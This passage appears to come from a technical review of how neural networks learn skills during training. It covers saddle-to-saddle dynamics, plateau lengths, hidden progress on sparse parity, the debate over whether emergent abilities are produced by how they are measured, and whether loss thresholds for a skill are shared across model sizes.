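The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and layers that start balanced and without interference between components. Saxe and colleagues also compared the solution with a network of tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off for large ones. The solution becomes less accurate once such a network leaves its nearly linear range.

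The derivation also treats training as a smooth flow, but real training estimates each slope from a random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) added this noise to the equations and found that it mainly changes the timing: the networks still learned the components in order of strength, but each took longer. The noise along a component peaked shortly before the network had fully learned it. The mathematics assumes balanced layers aligned with the components, but the qualitative results also held in experiments without those assumptions.

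### From one saddle to the next

When a and b are both zero, both slopes are zero and training cannot start. This point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, like the height of the ground at a mountain pass. With s = 1, the loss there is 0.5. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers it to 0.490, while moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 0.510. Near a saddle the slopes are almost zero, so the loss falls very slowly until the weights have moved far enough in a descending direction.

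That direction may lead straight to another saddle. In the example with two components, the network has learned the strong component at one such saddle, but the weak one is still near zero. The loss is almost flat there too, which produces the pause between the drops.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why such a sequence tends to run from simple functions to complex ones. They call a function simple if the network could express it with few units. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network slides across an image).

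The argument begins with the best network that has only one neuron. Suppose that neuron's output weight is 3. A two-neuron network can compute the same function by using two copies of the neuron, with output weights 1 and 2. All slopes of the loss are zero at the one-neuron optimum, and the slopes for the copies are proportional to the original ones, so they are also zero. The larger network is therefore stuck at the smaller network's best solution, even though a second, different neuron could reduce the loss. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle. The same construction works for any number of neurons, so every large network has a series of saddles that correspond to the solutions of smaller networks.

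The network can also stay effectively simple as training moves it from one of these solutions to the next. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving as though it had one fewer neuron. Random starting weights are never exactly identical, but during training they can come close to such an arrangement and stay near it for a long time. Each plateau then ends when one more neuron begins to compute something different from the others.

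How the weights get close to such an arrangement depends on the architecture. In a linear network, the strongest component outgrows the others in every neuron, so all the neurons line up with it. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the exponential step, the heads grow faster than exponentially, and the one with the largest starting weights outgrows the rest. For instance, if two quantities start at 0.010 and 0.008 and each grows at a rate equal to its own square, the larger reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller is still at about 0.04.

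Zhang and colleagues derived different predictions from the two mechanisms and confirmed them in simulations:

- Adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus, because with more random starting values the largest ones lie closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network made little difference.
- Giving all components the same strength removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear attention.

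Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both cases, and when these weights are large enough, networks generally don't learn in stages. Two-layer tanh networks probably don't either. Their neurons line up early in training, as in a linear network, but a tanh network with lined-up neurons doesn't behave like a tanh network with a single neuron, so nothing guides it towards the next saddle.

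The sequence of saddles also exists in deep networks, including ones with ordinary attention, but the account of how training moves from one saddle to the next covers only two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers of a transformer would bring in new units at each stage, or whether the transformer might bring in whole layers instead.

### How long the first plateau lasts

Two 2025–26 papers analyse how deeper, nonlinear networks leave the saddle near zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. They prove that along the fastest way out of the saddle, the later layers carry little more than a single combination of the inputs, while the first few layers may be more complex. They conjecture that the network then visits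 a series of further saddles.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the escape takes. Suppose the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size. The signal has to pass through all r small layers, and the slope for each of them contains the product of the other r − 1. If the small weights have a common size w, they grow roughly as

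dw/dt ≈ Γw^(r−1)

up to a constant. Here Γ measures how strongly the target output correlates with the inputs, taken one by one and combined into a single number. For r = 2 this is the exponential growth of the two-weight network. For larger r the start is much slower.

| Layers with small starting weights | First plateau is proportional to | Effect of making those weights ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
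| 1 | 1/Γ | Almost none |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | Adds a fixed amount of time |
| 3 | 1/(εΓ) | About 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | About 100 times as long |

Researchers already knew the logarithmic and power-law delays from deep linear networks, where all layers start small and the total depth sets the exponent. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the delays persist with smooth nonlinear neurons, and that their scaling depends on the number of small layers. The total depth, the width and the choice of smooth neuron change the length of the plateau only by a constant factor. They tested the formula on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used one run condition to fix the unknown constant, then closely predicted the escape times for other starting sizes and targets.

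A second result shows that skills can also arrive together. If the network has a single output and the target contains several features, the network starts learning all of them as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the data fix in advance. The features' correlations with the inputs can also partly cancel each other, which lowers Γ and lengthens the plateau even if each feature is as strong as before.

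The theory covers fully connected networks with one output and squared-error loss, and it describes training only through the first escape. Its formula makes no prediction unless Γ is greater than zero, meaning that at least one input helps predict the answer by itself.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

Sparse parity is a task with no such hints. Each input is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k particular inputs out of n, but the network isn't told which ones. In the previous section's linear-map task, each output bit was a parity of three inputs out of 16. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied the problem with a single label, using new random examples at every step. If three of 50 inputs matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

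Most of the networks tested stayed at chance accuracy for a long time, then rapidly reached perfect accuracy. Several observations contradict the idea that training wanders at random until it happens upon the right inputs. In a million runs on a small version of the problem, no network succeeded early, whereas under random search, success is more likely to come in the first moments than at any later time. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples followed. Widening the network also soon stopped helping, though it should speed up a random search by running more guesses in parallel.

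Alternatively, the slopes could point towards the right inputs from the start, but only faintly. Barak and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, so it is active when most inputs are positive. With a simple loss that rewards agreement between output and label, each weight is pushed by the average of label × input over the examples where the neuron is active.

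Suppose there are five inputs and the label is x₁x₂. For the weight on x₁, label × input is x₁x₂x₁, which equals x₂. Since the neuron is active when most inputs are positive, x₂ is usually positive in those examples, and the average is 3/16. For an irrelevant input such as x₃, label × input is x₁x₂x₃. This product is more weakly related to the neuron's activity, and its average is −1/16. The relevant weights therefore grow and the irrelevant ones shrink, even though the neuron cannot yet predict anything and could never express the parity alone.

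With more inputs the difference becomes very faint, and detecting it from the starting point takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. A single small batch is mostly noise, but over many steps the noise largely cancels and the difference adds up. To detect this buildup, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. It rose throughout the plateau, while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it followed a different course when they trained on meaningless labels. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, this measure doesn't require knowing the finished algorithm, but it can't be used to tell what the network is about to learn.

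They also proved that a plateau can take up almost the whole run. In an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums together, each over its own group of inputs, the error stays above 49% for nearly all the training time when k is at least 3 and the groups are large. The updates in this setting have no randomness, so noise cannot cause the delay.

Two of the tested designs, with at least 100 neurons that raise their input to the power k, improved steadily on parity from the start, without a plateau. The proof for ReLU networks covers only specially chosen starting weights and enormous batches, although in practice networks with ordinary random weights succeeded even with one example per step. The experiments were also small, with up to 30 inputs and at most four relevant ones in the main series. On larger problems, training times grew faster than the simple power law.

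### How many inputs at once

Parity is an extreme case because the relevant inputs don't help the network until it uses all of them. In most tasks, using some of them already improves performance. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference between tasks with a quantity they call leap complexity.

When each input is +1 or −1, any target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one product adds when the products are ordered to bring in new inputs as gradually as possible.

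| Target | New inputs at each stage | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 |

The top two targets depend on the same four inputs, but only the first lets the network find them one at a time. The term z₁ correlates with the label by itself, so the network finds it quickly. Once the network relies on z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and the remaining inputs follow in the same way. The target in the second row has no easier term to start from, so the network must find all four inputs together.

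If d is the number of inputs, the number of training steps grows roughly as d^(L−1) for a leap L of 2 or more, and roughly as d for a leap of 1. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the staircase takes about 100 steps and the bare product about a million. Adding the single term z₁z₂ to the bare product lowers its leap to 2 and the estimate to about 100 steps. The length of the plateau before a hard skill can therefore depend heavily on whether learning part of the skill also lowers the training loss.

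Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on a target function with 100 inputs, whose successive products added one, four, four and five new inputs. The error fell in stages separated by plateaus as the network learned each product in turn. This is saddle-to-saddle learning again, but here the target function determines how long each plateau lasts.

The general rule is a conjecture that excludes some exceptional targets. The proof covers two-layer networks learning a limited class of targets from Gaussian inputs, under a modified procedure that trains the layers separately. It shows that training moves from saddle to saddle, but only for cases where each leap is at least as large as the one before. Both the conjecture and the proof assume that the inputs are independent, that only a small, fixed number of them matter, and that the network sees each example only once.

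### Which assumptions survive in a language model

Of the assumptions in the parity analysis, seeing each example once fits pre-training best, and independent inputs fit worst, because neighbouring words are strongly related. A model that has learned half of a grammatical rule also usually predicts better than one that has learned none of it. Language should therefore offer many more partial solutions that improve prediction than parity does, which may be one reason why so many skills improve gradually. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent language tasks contain subtasks that resemble parity.

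The explanation based on small starting weights is less certain to apply to transformers. In a fully connected network, each layer with small weights weakens the signal it passes on, and these effects multiply across layers to cause a long delay in learning. A transformer layer adds its result to the existing representation, so the signal gets through even if the layer contributes almost nothing. The saddle near zero that Rawal and DeWeese analyse should therefore matter less for the network as a whole. Within a single attention head, however, the output still depends on a product of several sets of weights, and this kind of dependence causes the attention plateaus described in the previous section.

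These theories mostly describe plain gradient descent, in which a tiny slope produces a tiny update. The optimizers that developers use for language models rescale each weight's update according to the size of its recent slopes, which should shorten the time training spends near a saddle. Sudden changes evidently still happen with these optimizers, because the Pythia models were trained with one and some of their skills appeared between neighbouring checkpoints.

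The formulas for plateau length are therefore unlikely to give the right number of steps for a language model. The feedback behind them is more general, and it implies that supplying one part of a skill should help a model learn the rest sooner. This happened when researchers gave small transformers the right attention pattern or parts of an induction head. During pre-training, a model learns many things on different schedules, so its total loss can fall smoothly even if each one follows an S-curve.

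## Does measurement create the jumps or hide them?

An average can hide sudden improvements, but the choice of score can also make a skill that improves gradually seem to appear all at once. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict scoring explains the reported cases of emergence with scale. In their view, the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, and the choice of score turns this smooth decline into an apparent jump.

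### How a strict score creates a jump

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when all ten are right, which has probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
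| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from nine to five, but the exact-match score stays below 0.1%. Raising p to 0.9 corrects four more tokens on average and brings the score to 35%. Multiple-choice scoring has a threshold instead. With two options, a model gets no credit as its probability for the right one rises from 0.10 to 0.49, then full credit when it reaches 0.51.

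Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the improvement became smooth. A small test can also make a weak model look completely unable to do the task. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. With more questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

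They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. The jumps that Google's LaMDA models showed under multiple-choice scoring disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

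These comparisons involve finished models, but the arithmetic is the same for checkpoints. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99 during a run, the exact-match score stays near zero for a while and then climbs. If checkpoints were saved only at the start and end, a chart would show the score jumping from 0.1% to 90%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) describes the same effect in finished models.

A logarithmic time axis can also mislead. If a chart shows Pythia's training this way from step 1 to step 143,000, steps 65,000 to 130,000 take up about 6% of the width, although they make up 45% of the run. A skill that improves steadily over those steps looks like a late jump. The first 1,000 steps take up 58% of the width, so a very quick early change can look gradual.

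### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous scores. The loss fell more steeply when induction heads formed, and BERT's attention on grammatically linked words rose sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that correct-answer probability and the Brier score also start to improve only once pre-training loss falls below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds still split into groups when they used the loss on each answer's worst token.

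*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for jumps in several continuous measures, including average word length, vocabulary and the difference between probability distributions. The measures jumped together, which the paper interprets as a real reorganization. A single badly chosen score could not produce this pattern, but the measures are not independent evidence, because one change in the model's output can affect all of them.

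The BIG-Bench analysis can miss large jumps because its formula depends heavily on how flat the curve is beforehand. To flag possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The typical change is 10 points, so the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence despite the 70-point rise at the end. Scores of 5.0%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90% would give 850. This doesn't affect the 92% figure, which comes from hand-labelled cases.

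A jump that comes from strict scoring can also be hard to forecast. Windows on Theory points out that people may not know how to break a task into predictable parts until they have solved it. So a developer who can forecast the loss of a model with ten times the compute may still be unable to forecast which new tasks it will solve.

Continuous scores can also change quickly even when the network changes gradually. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, and let z be the logit of the right one minus the logit of the wrong one. The probability of the right token is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The table shows how this probability changes as z rises at a constant rate.

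| z | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Loss | 6.00 | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Exact match on ten such tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 28% | 83% | 98% |

The probability rises 76 percentage points in the middle third of the period, although z moves no faster then. The loss falls fastest at the beginning, when the probability has barely moved. A jump in probability is therefore stronger evidence of a sudden change in the model if the loss on the same token was also flat beforehand.

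Even a sudden drop in the loss doesn't prove that the network has changed in kind. The two-weight network in the previous section follows the same equation throughout, and its rapid improvement is the middle of an S-curve. Lowering the learning rate or changing the training data can also improve a score quickly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed emergent ability persists across different scores, test subsets and prompts, and whether there is evidence of a mechanism. The experiments that made induction heads easier to form provide such evidence, because they changed the timing of the improvement.

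### How an average hides jumps

A smoother score can hide real jumps as well as remove artificial ones. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition, its loss on different digits of the answer dropped sharply at different times. Edit distance adds up the errors across digits, so with widely spaced checkpoints it could show steady improvement even though the model learned each digit suddenly.

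Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the same thing happens to a language model's total loss. They propose that models learn a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and number them from the most to the least frequently used. The model assumes the following:

- Each skill is either learned or not.
- The share of predictions that need skill k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant.
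- The time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to this share, because a rarer skill gets less training signal per step.

The shape of the loss curve follows in a few steps:

1. Learning skill k takes time proportional to k^(1+a).
2. By time t, the network has therefore learned about n skills, where n is proportional to t^(1/(1+a)).
3. The remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the unlearned skills. Adding up k^(−(1+a)) for all k above n gives approximately n^(−a)/a.
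4. Substituting for n, the remaining loss falls as t^(−a/(1+a)).

The remaining loss is the loss above the level the network would reach if it learned every skill. With a = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, and the learning times to 1, 4, 9, and so on. The network has learned ten skills by time 100 and a hundred by time 10,000, and the remaining loss falls about tenfold in between. Learning the tenth skill removes about 10% of the loss left at that point, but learning the hundredth removes only about 1%, so although all the improvement comes in jumps, they soon become too small to see.

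The model also covers emergence with network size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its size N, and the remaining loss falls as N^(−a). Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores an important effect of size, which is that larger networks also learn more efficiently.

They tested the idea on multitask sparse parity, which has 500 subtasks. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label that selects the subtask. For each subtask, the network must determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow the power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

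The average fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. Michaud and colleagues point out that learning time grew only as the 0.81 power of a subtask's rarity, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. But under the model's formula, this correction raises the exponent only to about 0.35. The rest of the gap may arise because the list of subtasks is finite, while the derivation assumes there are always more skills to learn.

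The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. Because there was only one run per size, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

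They also tried to identify skills by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups according to which weight changes would help the network predict them. One group consisted of tokens that continue a number sequence. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while their model predicts −1.08 from Pythia's scaling. But the measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, and on multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

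A smooth loss curve therefore fits the quantization model but isn't evidence for it, because skills that each improve gradually would also produce a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They accept that treating language-model scaling as a smooth process may be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many hidden jumps.

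### When one skill finishes before the next begins

Learning a skill takes time, so a network may start learning one skill before it has finished the last. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens. Their model for multitask sparse parity gives each subtask a built-in function that already computes the right parity, multiplied by the product of two weights. This product is the subtask's strength, and it follows the S-curve of the two-weight network from a starting value u₀ to a final value s. The speed is proportional to the subtask's frequency p, so halving the frequency doubles both the wait before the rise and the duration of the rise.

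Suppose that a skill begins when it reaches 5% of its final strength and finishes at 95%. Skill k then finishes before skill k + 1 begins if

2 ln 19 < (pₖ/pₖ₊₁ − 1) × ln[(s/u₀ − 1)/19]

A smaller starting strength helps separate the skills because it lengthens every wait but not the rises. A larger gap in frequency also helps. The table applies the condition with a = 0.6.

| Skills | Frequency of the later skill, relative to the earlier one | Starting strength needed to keep them separate, relative to final strength |
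|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | Below about 1/350 |
| 2 and 3 | 52% | Below about 1/12,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 70% | Below about 1/17,000,000 |

The further down the list two neighbouring skills are, the more similar their frequencies, so for any given starting strength, neighbours far enough down are learned at overlapping times. A network could therefore learn its most common skills one at a time and its rare ones in overlapping groups.

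Nam and colleagues compared the model with a two-layer neural network. They first trained the network on one parity task, which it learned 22 times more slowly than the model, since a real network also has to discover which bits matter. With only this difference in speed corrected, the model predicted when each of five skills would begin to appear in a network trained on all five. The real network took longer to finish learning each skill because it used several neurons that grew at different speeds. In a transformer trained on five skills, the starting times also followed the predicted power law.

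Because the parity functions are built in, the model is solvable but doesn't explain how a network finds the relevant bits. It also doesn't cover skills that depend on one another.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

In multitask sparse parity, a label identifies the skill each example needs, so researchers can plot a separate curve for each skill. Ordinary text has no such labels. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding groups of examples that improve together.

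POLCA tracks the loss on each predicted token separately and divides every change among directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the weights, such as raising one weight by 2 for every 1 that another falls. Between two checkpoints,

change in loss from one direction ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in that direction

plus a correction for curvature. For example, suppose that the weights move 0.1 in each of two directions, where the slopes are −2 and +1.5. The movements change the token's loss by −0.20 and +0.15, so the total falls by only 0.05. Looking at the total alone would hide most of what happened.

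At regular intervals during training, Kangaslahti and colleagues picked the direction in which the training loss curved most sharply, at right angles to the directions they already had. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over the run. For each token and remaining direction, they added up the changes in loss over time to get a curve, then used a clustering algorithm to group tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

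One test used a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss separated the answer's digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry. POLCA did separate the digits that needed a carry from the rest. The table compares several ways of splitting the loss. A "hidden breakthrough" is a cluster whose curves make their sharpest turn, on average, after step 1,000, by which time the total loss had levelled off.

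| What the clustering used | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes due to individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA's directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

With random inputs, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need a carry, so a share of 51.4% means almost no sorting. POLCA repeats the clustering for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce one good cluster, so the rows for individual weights and random directions are fairer comparisons. Carries can be found with random directions almost as well as with POLCA's, but random directions show very few late changes.

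The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also loose, because it depends only on when a curve turns most sharply, not on how large the turn is. Every curve has such a point, so some of the 35.5% could be fairly gentle changes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved one way, while similar phrases, such as items in a list, moved the other. Clustering by ordinary loss found breakthroughs only very early in training. However, English has no list of correct skills, and the researchers chose the final descriptions by looking at typical examples.

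Splitting a smooth curve into parts can itself create jumps, because a sudden fall in one part can cancel a sudden rise in another without any sudden change in what the model can do. There would be stronger evidence of a change in ability if undoing the weights' movement along one direction left the model unable to carry but still able to add digits that don't need carrying.

### One jump, several acquisitions

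The opposite mistake is to assume that one jump on a task means the network learned one skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) warns that we can't tell from such a jump whether the network learned a single reusable computation or several that it learned partly or together.

They first repeated the averaging result with 64 parity tasks of different frequencies. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on a typical task. They then built 32 tasks, each of which combines a bit that only that task uses with the parity of three bits, which it shares with seven other tasks. The answer is 0 if both parts are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each part is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so one can calculate the best possible result at each stage of learning.

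| Parts learned | Lowest possible loss, in bits | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 75% |
| One | 0.50 | 75% |
| Both | 0 | 100% |

A network that has learned neither part can reach 75% accuracy by always answering 1. Learning one part makes half the answers certain but leaves the other half at 50%, so the best accuracy is still 75%. Accuracy therefore jumps only once, when the network has learned both parts, while the loss can drop as it learns each one.

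On the task that Minniti and colleagues examined most closely, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.50 bits for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity. If it had learned both parts between two consecutive checkpoints, the recorded loss would have shown only one drop. This result comes from a single run, and Minniti and colleagues note that the loss levels don't prove that the network computes the two parts separately.

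They also looked for separate units in a small transformer that converts digits into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". For each prediction, they estimated how much each stretch of training lowered its loss. They described these estimates using 13 units, each of which either applied to a prediction or didn't. Three units developed almost entirely before the first checkpoint saved after training began, and the rest developed mostly between steps 250 and 1,500. The number of units depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose for adding another one.

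This description accounted for 45–53% of the variation in held-out predictions, depending on the layer. An equally large description that allowed partial and negative contributions accounted for 75–79%. So even on a task with a short list of known rules, all-or-nothing units miss a substantial part of how the network learns. Minniti and colleagues leave open how well such units would describe complex skills in language models, which may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

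## Do larger models reach the same skills sooner?

Whether skills come in separate units or develop gradually, a larger model might acquire the same ones from less text. In the invented table of addition scores, the 10-billion-parameter model passed after 30 billion tokens, while the 1-billion-parameter model needed up to 300 billion. If that pattern is general, size and training time could be two routes to the same state. People can mean quite different things by this:

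- Larger models need fewer tokens on average to gain a skill.
- A skill appears at the same pre-training loss in models of every size.
- A small model that trains for long enough gains every skill a larger one has.

Larger models usually reach a lower loss from the same amount of text, and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models also gained simple skills earlier on average. Induction heads are an exception. Aoyama and colleagues studied models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and found that size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed, whereas doubling the sequence length meant they formed after about 30% more tokens.

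### One curve for every size

Du, Zeng and colleagues made the main case for a shared loss threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on 12 tasks, six in each language, ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to exam questions and mathematical word problems.

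Plotted against pre-training loss, the scores for all three model sizes fell on the same curve for each task. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese translation. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

The result could have been different, because two models could have the same pre-training loss and be good at different things. That loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas the probability of a correct answer depends on the loss for that answer.

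Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each had its own learning-rate schedule, so these were finished models rather than checkpoints from longer runs. For each task, their final scores also largely fell on one curve. None did clearly better than chance on the four hard tasks.

Continuous scores show the same thresholds, except that the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval improved earlier. That early improvement brought it no lower than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter. A model can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in wrong answers.

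On this basis, Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pre-training loss but present in models with lower loss. This definition covers emergence with scale and emergence during training, because more parameters and more training both lower the loss.

However, a shared loss threshold does not make model size and training time fully interchangeable. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. In their fit, increasing either model size or data tenfold roughly halves its term. Suppose the constant is 1.7, the size term is 0.4 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and the data term is 0.4 after 100 billion tokens. If a skill appears at a loss of 2.2, the size and data terms must add up to at most 0.5 for a model to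 have it.

| Model size (parameters) | Loss after unlimited training | Tokens needed to reach a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.5 | Never reaches it |
| 1 billion | 2.1 | 10 trillion |
| 10 billion | 1.9 | About 260 billion |

The 1-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss as the model ten times its size, but it needs about 38 times as much text and four times as much computation. The smallest model never reaches that loss. So if skills depend on loss alone, some small models will never learn some of them.

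### What the threshold depends on

Du and colleagues used the same training data, tokenizer and architecture for all their models, and a loss value such as 2.2 means little outside those conditions. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each token harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. The loss also depends on the text, since some text is harder to predict.

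Du and colleagues also checked different models by reading scores and losses off the published charts for LLaMA, Meta's model family. Most points for the four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, followed the same trend. In the first tenth of its training, though, the largest model scored worse than smaller ones with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing in the charts could have caused this, but they couldn't test this without the checkpoints.

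Newer work supports the single curve when the data stay fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities even when their architectures vary at random, but adds that the curve for a given task can be irregular and that some capabilities get worse as the loss falls. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several strategies for expanding the training data and also finds one curve for all strategies and sizes. However, that curve averages scores over several benchmarks. For tasks on which the models were close to chance, such as GSM8K, the curve shows how well they predicted the text of the right answer, so it gives little evidence about when they began to solve the problems.

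Models trained on different data may not share a single curve relating loss to task performance. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that openly available models with the same average loss on a task's text can differ in how well they do the task.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments that removed one skill's tokens at a time from the training loss but kept all the text as input, so the model got no direct practice in predicting those tokens. This delayed the skill by a predictable amount, and the model partly made up for the missing practice by improving on everything else. For two skills, judging king safety in chess and naming countries' capitals, the researchers could calculate the delay from one model that had all the practice and one that had none. The loss threshold for a skill therefore depends on the dataset,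 and a model with a low overall loss can still be late to learn a skill if its data provide little practice in it.

### The same thresholds in a small task

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the threshold idea on transformers with 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. Each input mixes stretches of several sequences. Each sequence has its own rule for turning one list of five numbers into the next. A label at the start of each stretch identifies its sequence, and when a label reappears, the model must continue that sequence from where it stopped. To predict the first list after the label, the model must use the label to identify the sequence. From the second list onwards, it can also use the numbers it has just seen.

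The larger models learned to resume a sequence after fewer training examples. But when Daniels and colleagues plotted performance against loss on held-out data, the four sizes improved at similar losses. Predictions of the first list improved sharply at a loss of about 0.065, and predictions of the second at just over 0.1. (These are squared errors, so they aren't comparable with the losses of language models.) In one of the comparisons, however, the smallest model, which they call "tiny", began to predict the first list at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did. That gap is considerable relative to these thresholds, and it means that the tiny model gained the skill at an earlier stage of its general progress.

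The thresholds are better evidence than the difference in speed, because the models trained with different batch sizes. The tiny model used 2,048 examples per step and the largest used 640, so the tiny model made less than a third as many updates over the same number of examples. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads take more tokens to form when batches are larger, and a similar effect may have slowed the smaller models here.

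### Successes and failures at the same size

One training run per size cannot show how much otherwise identical models differ by chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, they marked the position of each digit in the inputs and had the models write the digits of their answers in reverse order.

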